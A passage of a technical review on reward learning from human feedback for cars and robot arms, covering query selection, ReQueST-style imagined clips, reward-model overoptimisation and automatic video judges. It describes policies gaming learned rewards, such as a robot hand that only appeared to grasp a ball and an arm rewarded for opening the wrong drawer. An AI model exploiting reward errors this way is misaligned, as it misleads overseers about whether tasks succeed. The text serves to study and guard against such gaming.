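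Some standard ways of exploring fail completely if they decide when to ask as well as how to act. *Optimism* assumes that uncertain actions are as good as they could plausibly be, and *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were true. Schulze and Evans point out that both plan as though the rewards were known, and a learner that knows the rewards has no reason to spend human effort on seeing them. Such a method therefore never asks and learns nothing about the reward.

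### States that are never worth a question

When there is more than one state, the learner also has to decide where to ask. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with an environment they call the "long-Y", a corridor that splits into two branches. The learner must walk the whole corridor whatever its policy, and its only choice is which branch to take.

Let the rewards in the corridor add up to S, and let the two branches give rewards a and b. The possible returns are then S + a and S + b. S appears in both, so knowing it cannot change which branch the learner chooses, however uncertain the learner is about it, but knowing a can. In the experiment, the learner's initial belief about each reward was a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. If it knew a exactly, it would take the first branch when a was positive and otherwise the second, where it expects a reward of 0. Knowing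 a would therefore raise its average return by the average of the larger of a and 0, which is about 0.4 per episode.

One of their rules sets the number of times to query a state-action pair at

N = k × episodes left × value of knowing the reward ÷ c

where k sets how eager the learner is to ask. With the experiment's 4,096 episodes, k = 1 and a query cost of 10, the rule starts out as follows.

| State | Value of knowing its reward | Queries allowed |
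|---|---|---|
| Any part of the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| The end of either branch | 0.4 per episode | about 160 |

Rules of this kind did better than the others in the long-Y. In a plain chain of states with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward but asked so often that they did worse overall. They may have asked so often because they were allowed 160 queries for one state. Krueger and colleagues think a smaller k might help.

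Asking wherever the reward model is most uncertain would waste most of the questions in the long-Y, because at first the model is as uncertain about the corridor as about the branches. For a car, the corridor corresponds to anything it cannot influence, such as a passenger's annoyance at roadworks on the only route. Such situations are rarer than this example suggests, since a car can nearly always drive the same stretch faster or slower. The annoyance also becomes worth asking about if engineers want to reuse the reward model in another town, where there is a way round the roadworks.

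Schulze and Evans built a planner, BAMCP++, that simulates possible futures, including what the learner would find out by asking. In a three-state version of the long-Y, it asked at the fork and not at the unavoidable states. On 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, it scored 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each state-action pair the first N times it comes up. But on a ten-state task with the fork at the start, so that every later state mattered, the planner scored 32.9 and the simple rule 42.9, out of a possible 50. The planner ran the same 200,000 simulations per decision, but the tree of possible futures was much larger. The coarse grid for the two-joint arm has 160,000 states, which is too many for planning queries this carefully.

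### When labels are rationed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a related problem, *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the learner sees its reward on only a few steps or episodes but is judged on its performance across all of them. The number of labels is limited, instead of each label having a price, and the learner does not necessarily choose which steps or episodes are labelled.

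The unlabelled steps are still useful because they show what each action leads to. Without any human judgement, a car can learn that braking takes longer on a wet road. Krueger and colleagues note that it may help to learn how the environment behaves before deciding what to ask.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, turn this order of work into an algorithm with a guarantee. The learner first explores without any reward and stores the state-action pairs it meets. It then repeatedly picks the stored pair on which the reward functions still in play disagree most. A person marks all the chosen pairs "good" or "bad" in one batch, and the algorithm fits a reward to the marks and plans a policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of queries is at most about

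H × D² ÷ m²

H is the number of steps in an episode. D measures the complexity of the set of functions that could describe the person's answers. If the chance of a "good" answer depends on a weighted sum of d known features, D is roughly d. The margin m measures how far the person's answers are from coin-flipping. Someone who marks each pair correctly at least 80 per cent of the time has a margin of 0.3. At 55 per cent the margin is 0.05, and the limit on queries is 36 times higher.

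The formula includes neither the number of states nor the accuracy required of the policy. Exploration grows with both, but it needs no human judgement. In a small simulation, choosing queries this way took about 70 queries, while asking without selection took about 200 to reach the same policy.

This is an encouraging answer to the arithmetic of billions of state-action pairs, but it rests on assumptions that cars and limbs hardly meet:

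- The person's answers must follow some function in a set that engineers specify beforehand. If courtesy depends on ten known features, D is about 10. If each pair could have any reward at all, D is the number of pairs and the saving disappears. Nobody has a short list of features for courtesy, or for natural arm movement.
- The margin must hold for every pair. Suppose 5 per cent of passengers approve of pulling out into a two-second gap and 95 per cent into an eight-second gap, with approval rising smoothly in between. At some gap exactly half approve, and the margin there is zero. Kong and Yang say that a weaker condition on the noise would also do, but close calls remain the expensive ones.
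- A pair must deserve the same mark whenever it occurs, although real trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does.
- The guarantee for a learner that explores covers environments with a limited number of states, or ones whose behaviour follows a linear formula in known features. The learner must also explore thoroughly, which for a car would include pulling out in front of lorries.

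The number of queries also depends on the episode length, so it can be large even though it is independent of the number of states. A 30-second turn at ten decisions a second has 300 steps. With D = 10 and m = 0.3, the formula gives about 330,000 queries, or 74 hours at 0.8 seconds each. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of an upper limit, and it is partly this high because the algorithm learns a separate reward for each step of the episode.

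### What guides the choice in practice

Researchers who work with neural networks usually replace the exact value of a question with something easier to compute. Most often they use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, though choosing questions this way worsened performance on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* reports an experiment with simulated users that left out one kind of query at a time. Without disagreement queries, the reward model did worse at recognising handwritten digits and at a simple navigation task. In a car racing game, it did worst without queries showing behaviour it predicted to be bad. Disagreement is useful only when the ensemble's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. If the training data never shows a car leaving the road, the networks may all be wrong about it in the same way,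 and their agreement would hide the error.

When a robot has a definite goal, engineers can ask whether it succeeded. This is called a *goal query*, and one answer covers a whole attempt. Krueger and colleagues mention an experiment by Daniel and colleagues (2014) in which people rated how well a robot had grasped an object. According to Schulze and Evans, the software selected the movements worth rating with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses trials by their predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. Goal queries suit an arm that has to pick up a cup, but the answers do not show whether the movement looked natural, or whether a car forced someone to brake while completing its turn.

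Engineers can also get more use out of existing labels through *reward propagation*, which extends rewards from labelled moments to similar unlabelled ones. Suppose a person labels every tenth frame of a driving recording, giving +1 to frame 0 and −1 to frame 10. If each frame in between takes the average of its two neighbours, the reward falls by 0.2 per frame and reaches zero at frame 5. This is reasonable if the car drifts slowly out of its lane. But if the car hits a bollard at frame 7, the collision receives only −0.4, compared with −0.2 for the frame before it. Labelling every fifth frame would shorten the gaps between labels, but a sudden event within a gap could still receive the wrong reward.

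A reward model trained on the labelled part of a set of recordings can likewise label the rest. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) considered this approach for learning entirely from recordings. They objected that the labels would cover only what the recordings contain. They also objected that, without a simulator, engineers might have no way to check the resulting policy except by risking a real accident.

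### Judging a crash that never happened

Dangerous moments are the ones a reward model most needs and a careful driver least often supplies, which is why the ratio ρ of observations to useful examples climbs so high. ReQueST, the method that generates imagined behaviour for a person to judge, avoids waiting for them. For the car racing game it works like this:

1. The software drives at random, with nobody giving rewards, and records what happens. It trains one network to compress each screen image to 32 numbers and another to predict how those numbers change after each action.
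2. Starting from a real recorded image, an optimiser adjusts an imagined sequence of 50 actions to make it informative. It produces four kinds of clip: one on which the reward models disagree, one with high predicted reward, one with low predicted reward and one unlike anything labelled so far.
3. The user labels every step "good" (a new stretch of road), "unsafe" (off the road) or "neutral".
4. An ensemble of four networks trains on all the labels so far, and the software generates new clips with the updated networks. This continues until the user is satisfied.
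5. The car then drives by planning. It imagines 50 steps ahead, picks the actions with the highest predicted reward, takes the first one and plans again.

In the clips with low predicted reward, the car leaves the road as fast as it can. In those with high predicted reward, it drives along the road and takes a bend. In the clips chosen for disagreement, it drives to the edge of the road and slows down.

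Engineers still set part of the reward by hand. In the racing game, "good" was worth 10, "unsafe" −1 and "neutral" 0. If the networks give a step a 90 per cent probability of being unsafe and a 10 per cent probability of being good, it scores 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, slightly better than a neutral step. The researchers chose these numbers to keep the car from being too cautious. In the navigation task, where they wanted the learner to avoid a trap, they used 1 for "good" and −10 for "unsafe".

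In the racing game, ReQueST produced better driving than labelling real drives, whether the car drove at random or followed the current reward model. The real drives were too alike and rarely left the road. ReQueST also did better than labelling random imagined drives, so both the imagined drives and the optimiser helped. However, a program with access to the true reward gave all the labels, and each result comes from only three runs. In the navigation task, where the learner would start from a different place after training, ReQueST found a trap that real experience never reached. When the start did not change, it did no better than the methods that used real experience, and sometimes did worse.

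The method starts with random driving, which is dangerous outside a game. Rahtz and colleagues replaced it with recordings of people who were told to explore carefully. Their learner had to eat apples in a three-dimensional arena with a cliff edge, and contractors judged imagined clips by drawing a curve of the reward over time. The learner and its human demonstrators together fell off the edge between 3 and 20 times less often than a standard learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. But the learner ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner ate all three.

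Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring in the simulator, compared with 10 hours judging clips. People had to do the exploring to keep it safe, whereas Kong and Yang's learner explores by itself.

### A person drives inside the simulator

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) repeated ReQueST in the same racing game with human labels. The optimiser took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip, while the person waited. They had the person produce the clips instead, by driving inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys and going off the road on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds supplied all the clips. They call this method DROS when the person labels single steps, as in ReQueST.

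Their main method, DROPJ, uses comparisons with reasons. The person first says whether each of two clips is safe, and gives a preference only if both are. If only one clip is safe, the reward model is trained towards a probability of 1 that the safe clip is better. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a reward difference of 1.1 meets the target of 0.75, but no finite difference meets a target of 1. Training therefore separates the rewards of safe and unsafe clips more than those of fast and slow ones.

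| Method | Time per answer | Answers for the best model | Time spent answering | Time spent obtaining clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 1.66 seconds | 3,675 | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of waiting |
| DROS | 1.66 seconds | 2,205 | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |
| DROPJ | 7.88 seconds | 500 | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |

DROS drove better than ReQueST for any given number of labels, but the difference between their best models, tested over ten drives each, could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The two methods left the road about equally often. DROPJ left the road significantly less often than the same method without reasons. It also slowed down for bends, but covered somewhat less distance. One person gave nearly all the answers. A second person repeated the DROPJ labelling and, excluding pairs that either person skipped, disagreed with the first on 2 per cent of the pairs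 that involved danger and 23 per cent of the others. The model trained on the second person's answers never left the road in its tests.

Kazantzidis and colleagues count no unsafe moments during training, because the learner never drove on the real track. They exclude the 600 recorded drives used to build the simulator, in which the driver sometimes left the road deliberately. For real vehicles, they suggest using records of past failures, or staged failures such as a gentle stop against foam barriers.

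Such recordings are not always necessary. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the learner was about as safe as before, because people could still mark "too close to the edge" as bad. This works only if danger increases gradually. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between safe and broken. Prosthetic hands have the same problem.

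### When the simulator is wrong

A learned simulator makes mistakes, some of them obvious. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a reward of zero when they could not tell what was happening, so unclear clips were recorded as neutral. Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip such clips instead. Both of their labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, because the images were faulty or the case was debatable, so more than a quarter of the pairs produced no label.

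The car also plans with the simulator on the real track, so the simulator's errors affect its driving as well as the labels. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car still drove surprisingly well, especially with DROPJ. With ten drives, the car could manage only the simplest driving. Changing the colours of both the road and the grass also sharply reduced performance, although changing only one did little harm.

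A convincing mistake is harder to deal with, because nobody knows to skip it. For example, a simulated oncoming driver who always brakes would make a dangerous turn look acceptable. Rahtz and colleagues ran into a simple version of this problem in a second arena, where the learner had to avoid touching red blocks. If the blocks were out of view in the first frame, the simulator generated some in arbitrary places. They solved this by starting the learner where it was likely to see the blocks, but there is no way to ensure that a car at a junction starts with every cyclist in view.

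## Testing the reward model and stopping the policy from exploiting its errors

Engineers usually test a reward model on labels they kept back from its training. This measures how well the model predicts human judgements of behaviour like that in the data. But a policy trained on the model soon behaves in ways the data doesn't cover, because it moves towards whatever earns a high predicted reward, which includes both good behaviour and behaviour the model overrates.

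### A model that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose engineers have recorded 1,000 left turns at the junction. In 600 of them the car waited for a gap, in 390 it crept forward, and in the other ten it followed the car in front across the road without checking for traffic. Under the earlier made-up values, waiting is worth 8, creeping 6 and following 0. The reward model scores waiting and creeping correctly but gives following a 9, perhaps because those turns look smooth and it had only ten examples. It still scores 99 per cent of the recorded turns correctly.

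A policy that only maximises predicted reward will follow the car in front every time. The reward model predicts a reward of 9 for this, but the true reward is 0, so the model is now wrong about every turn the policy makes.

Engineers often hold a policy back by penalising changes in its behaviour. They usually measure the change with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. This takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to do something, and averages it over what the new policy does. It is zero if nothing has changed. The policy then maximises

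average predicted reward − w × KL

where w is the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each behaviour is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(predicted reward ÷ w). For the junction, it gives these results.

| Penalty weight w | Turns in which the car follows | KL | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
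| 1 | 4% | 0.3 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 48% | 1.8 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.125 | 98% | 4.4 | 9.0 | 0.2 |

Light training improves the driving because the policy mostly replaces creeping with waiting. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy replaces waiting with following. The predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then collapses. This is called *overoptimisation*.

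Rating an action too low does much less harm than rating it too high. If the model had rated following at −9, its error would have been just as large, but the car would have stopped following. A low rating matters mainly when the action is the best one, and even then the policy loses only the difference in true reward between that action and the one it chooses instead.

### When low error is enough

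*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the trained policy's true return. Simple versions of the guarantee and of its failure can be shown in a few lines.

Let ε be the model's average error over the data, and suppose that every possible state-action pair makes up at least a share d of the data. The error on any single pair is then at most ε/d. Adding up discounted errors over time, the predicted return of any policy is wrong by at most ε/(d(1 − γ)). The model could overrate the policy it selects by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so

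regret ≤ 2ε ÷ (d(1 − γ))

This guarantee requires data on every pair, including those that no sensible driver would produce. It also requires knowing the error in the reward itself, but comparisons don't determine the reward's level or scale. Even if both requirements are met, the guarantee is of little practical use. The lenient grid for the two-joint arm had 16 million pairs, so d is at most one in 16 million. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee a regret of at most 10, the average error would have to be at most about three billionths.

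The guarantee fails if some bad policy visits only pairs that together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model can give all those pairs the maximum reward, be right about everything else, and still have an average error below ε. The bad policy then earns the highest possible predicted return, so training may select it. Cars and arms can go wrong in so many ways that the data will nearly always miss some of them. This argument shows only that a model *can* fail while its average error is low, and experiments are needed to measure how often real models do.

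### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need true scores at many stages of training, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores from a "gold" reward model as the true ones. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

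They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

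reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets the early improvement and b the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL is 4 and falls back to zero when the KL is 16. Since the KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

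Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the data, but a policy can keep lengthening them well past the point where this helps. Random noise in the proxy score cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, only half of any predicted gain is real, but more optimisation still helps.

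Larger proxies had a smaller b, and the relationship was regular enough to predict the peak score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The threshold does not carry over to other tasks, since 700 comparisons were enough for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots.

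Testing against a gold model also leaves out the mistakes people make. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted those human judgements would still have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

### How much do more labels help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

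√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that engineers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful KL by only 2.3. Doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so 1,000 comparisons would have to become a trillion.

The proof assumes that the true scores of different answers are unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise, which could improve results in practice. Aouad and colleagues also trained real networks on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and in one set of tests their formula still explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. A straight line in M explained 57 per cent and plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the results are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly, but weaker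 evidence for the square root. The labels came from another gold model, so the formula still needs testing with people.

### When success and failure rise together

Engineers can at least notice when the true score falls, but in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that can grow while the true score improves. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from a general-purpose model, introduced in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), that scores videos of robots against a written instruction. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.

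| Reward used in training | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a physical robot, the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0 per cent for those trained on task completion. Success rates rose in both cases, so an engineer who checked only those rates would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer errors.

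Checking the reward model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The probability that Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was only 0.539. These made up about 17 per cent of all failures, and for the rest the probability was about 0.91:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm had achieved very little. These easy cases hid the model's inability to identify which drawer the instruction referred to.

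Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula behind the junction table. Under light training, a behaviour becomes more common if its average predicted reward exceeds the average for the behaviour it can replace. The average predicted reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though the model rated successes slightly higher. In some other runs with stronger optimisation, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and successes also became less common. The study covers only two simulated tasks and one physical one, but the mechanism could apply to any reward model that scores a failure as progress.

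### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning curve to k rounds of relabelling and retraining. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add up to d, the gold score is b × d × log k higher than with one round. Four rounds then add twice as much as two, and 16 rounds add twice as much as four.

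*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on language models, again with a gold model supplying the labels. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version worked best. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. Using fresh labels therefore requires repeating much of the policy's training as well as more human time.

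A KL penalty takes no human time, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased with KL at every checkpoint, so a stronger penalty would only have slowed their growth. A penalty also holds back useful changes, such as learning a manoeuvre the old policy hardly ever tried. No single KL limit is safe for every method, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

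Another option is to use an ensemble and trust its more pessimistic members, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. Suppose three models rate following at 12, 12 and 3, and all rate waiting at 8. The average for following is 9, so the car still follows. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score, 3. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is 18 here, so a multiple of 0.1 gives 7.2. With either rule, the car waits. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules, and plain averaging, from one formula:

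cautious reward = −w × log(average of exp(−reward ÷ w))

With w = 1, the formula gives 4.1. As w grows, the result approaches the average score, and as w shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average approximates this result.

Ensembles need more computing power, and they fail if every model makes the same mistake. They can also reject good behaviour that one model underrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that worst-case optimisation can reduce performance for this reason. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked better with larger reward models.

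The evidence on pessimism in general is mixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained to be pessimistic resisted exploitation even without a KL penalty. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that cautious training on old data can make exploitation worse when a language model later learns from new experience. So keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour at one stage does not make the next stage safe.

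Engineers can also stop training when human scores of the current behaviour stop improving. This detects errors that all the reward models share, as long as people can see what went wrong. But people have to score new behaviour at every checkpoint, and a single overall score would have missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues corrected the drawer reward without any labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. An arm that had opened only the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method requires a simulator in which engineers can move objects, and a task that should leave the other objects where they are. It does not suit a car at a junction,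 where the reward has to account for how the car affects other road users.

### A testing procedure

These results suggest testing the reward model in five steps, before and during the policy's training.

1. Hold out whole episodes, and also some whole junctions, users and raters. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting frames at random puts near-copies of the training data in the test. Report the error for each kind of failure separately.
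2. Run the untrained policy and have people sort its attempts into successes and named kinds of failure. Flag any failure with a higher average predicted reward than the behaviour it could replace. This is Luo and colleagues' check. It took them 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and its prediction held in all nine of their studies. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check can only find failures that someone has named and that the policy already commits.
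3. Search for overrated behaviour. Generate 1,000 clips, for instance, and show people the ones with the highest predicted reward. In simulation, engineers can also train a throwaway policy with no penalty and see what it does. ReQueST's clips with high predicted reward serve the same purpose.
4. Train the real policy for a while, then have people score a random sample of its behaviour without seeing the predictions. Repeat this as the policy changes, since the early Road Runner Blocker ran into trouble only after 16 million frames.
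5. Keep the test scores out of the training data. If engineers use them to retrain the reward model, they need a new sample for the next test.

The number of scores depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Suppose people watch 400 randomly chosen clips that the model rated as good, each from a different episode, and reject 20. The estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of

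0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.05 ± 0.021

or about 2.9 to 7.1 per cent. At seven seconds a clip, roughly the time people took to rate arm movements, this takes 47 minutes. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many clips. The interval covers only the luck of the sample, so mistakes by the raters add further uncertainty.

Comparing two checkpoints takes more work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 per cent, people need to score about 1,050 clips from each checkpoint, which takes two hours per checkpoint. Physical trials limit the sample size even more. Luo and colleagues ran 120 robot trials for each reward, so their 95 per cent interval for the 14-point difference in wrong-drawer failures was wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

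Rare dangers are the hardest to rule out. If people find no errors in n clips, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so after 300 clean clips it could still be 1 per cent. People would have to watch 30,000 clean clips, which takes 58 hours, to lower that limit to one in 10,000. The targeted search in step 3 may find such an error much sooner, but it cannot measure how common the error is.

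During training, the clearest sign of exploitation is that predicted reward keeps rising while human scores level off or fall. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between the learned reward and a trusted measure, along with the rate of "newly rewarded" failures. Averages can hide problems in the highest-scoring behaviour, so Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. These distributions moved apart again at high KL, even in later rounds. Other warning signs are growing disagreement within an ensemble and any type of failure that becomes more frequent, even if success is also rising.

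### Can accuracy on old data guide the choice?

Some robotics experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy in judging attempts can indicate how useful it will be for training policies. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out simulated attempts and the performance of policies trained on it. Liang and colleagues found that changes which helped their model rank unseen attempts also helped policies learn faster in two simulated tasks. On a real robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a RoboReward model that had ranked attempts less accurately. The RoboReward model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

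Results from language models are less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and equally accurate reward models could produce different policies. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, strongly predicted results for best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

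One reason is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to do. Their minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. A model that ranks waiting, creeping and pulling out correctly but scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 gives the car little to learn from. They also point out that accuracy on a fixed test set can be misleading if the policy's outputs differ from those in the test set.

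Another reason is that some errors do no harm. Shang and colleagues show that an overrated behaviour has little effect if the policy is unlikely enough to try it. This is compatible with the junction example, in which a behaviour with a 1 per cent chance took over, because their guarantee covers a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the behaviour has to be. In a simple case, the starting probability must be below about one in 110,000 for one unit of training time and one in 2.4 billion for two. These are cautious limits for a simplified policy in a single situation, so real policies may tolerate more.

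Some errors in the reward model help the policy learn. If a car often creeps and almost never waits, an accurate reward may first make it creep nearly every time, and the car may then take very long to discover waiting. A reward model that rates creeping too low avoids this. Shang and colleagues devised a measure of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

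The findings from robotics and language models are compatible. A reward model that cannot recognise success will usually train a poor policy, so accuracy is useful for comparing models that differ widely. It is less useful for choosing among several good models or judging whether the best one is safe to optimise. Robometer did better than its rival on the real robot, yet an arm trained with it learned to open the wrong drawer. Engineers can use held-out accuracy to discard weak reward models, but they still need to test the remaining ones by checking how policies trained with them behave.

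## Letting automatic judges give most of the rewards

Robometer, the model that rewarded an arm for opening the wrong drawer, needed no human labels for that task. Its developers adapted a *vision-language model*, a neural network trained on huge numbers of images and texts, to score videos of robots. Given a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", Robometer returns a number for how much progress the robot made. If such a judge is accurate enough, it can score thousands of attempts at new tasks, and people need to label only a few.

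### From a video to a reward

The simplest judges need no extra training. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes one method that measures how closely a camera image matches the instruction. Another uses as its reward the probability that a vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. These scores take no human time, but a probability of 0.6 does not mean that the task is 60 per cent complete. Engineers therefore have to rescale the scores or train the model further on videos with known progress.

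Some judges score an attempt only when it is over, while others score it throughout, so the change in score can serve as the reward. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as an arm lifts a cup, the reward is 0.3. If the arm then drops the cup and the score falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.4. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first, so repeatedly lifting and dropping the cup doesn't increase the total reward.

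### Making failures out of successes

A judge has to learn what failure looks like, but most public recordings of robots show successes, because people made them as demonstrations. For RoboReward, released in January 2026, Lee and colleagues turned recordings of successes into examples of failure in two ways.

The first way was to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, described each video and planned instructions for which the video would deserve different scores. A smaller language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them. The second way was to keep the instruction and cut the video off early, so that the robot appeared to stop partway.

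The scores run from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, and a 5 means it met every requirement. Lee and colleagues also included recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people scored real successes and failures. They used 45,072 episodes to train the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model.

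Training on the invented failures made the smaller model much more accurate. Its scores were wrong by 0.845 levels on average with all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of invented failure. On RoboArena episodes alone, the error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases, presumably because the training data already contained real failures from RoboArena.

Lee and colleagues chose progress scores over simple success marks after comparing them on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a judge's progress scores learned nearly as fast as those given the true reward, while policies trained on a judge's success marks did much worse. This may be because a success mark gives the same label to an attempt that nearly worked and one that never got started. Scoring progress on five levels worked about as well as using a continuous scale, and people find five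 levels easier to apply consistently.

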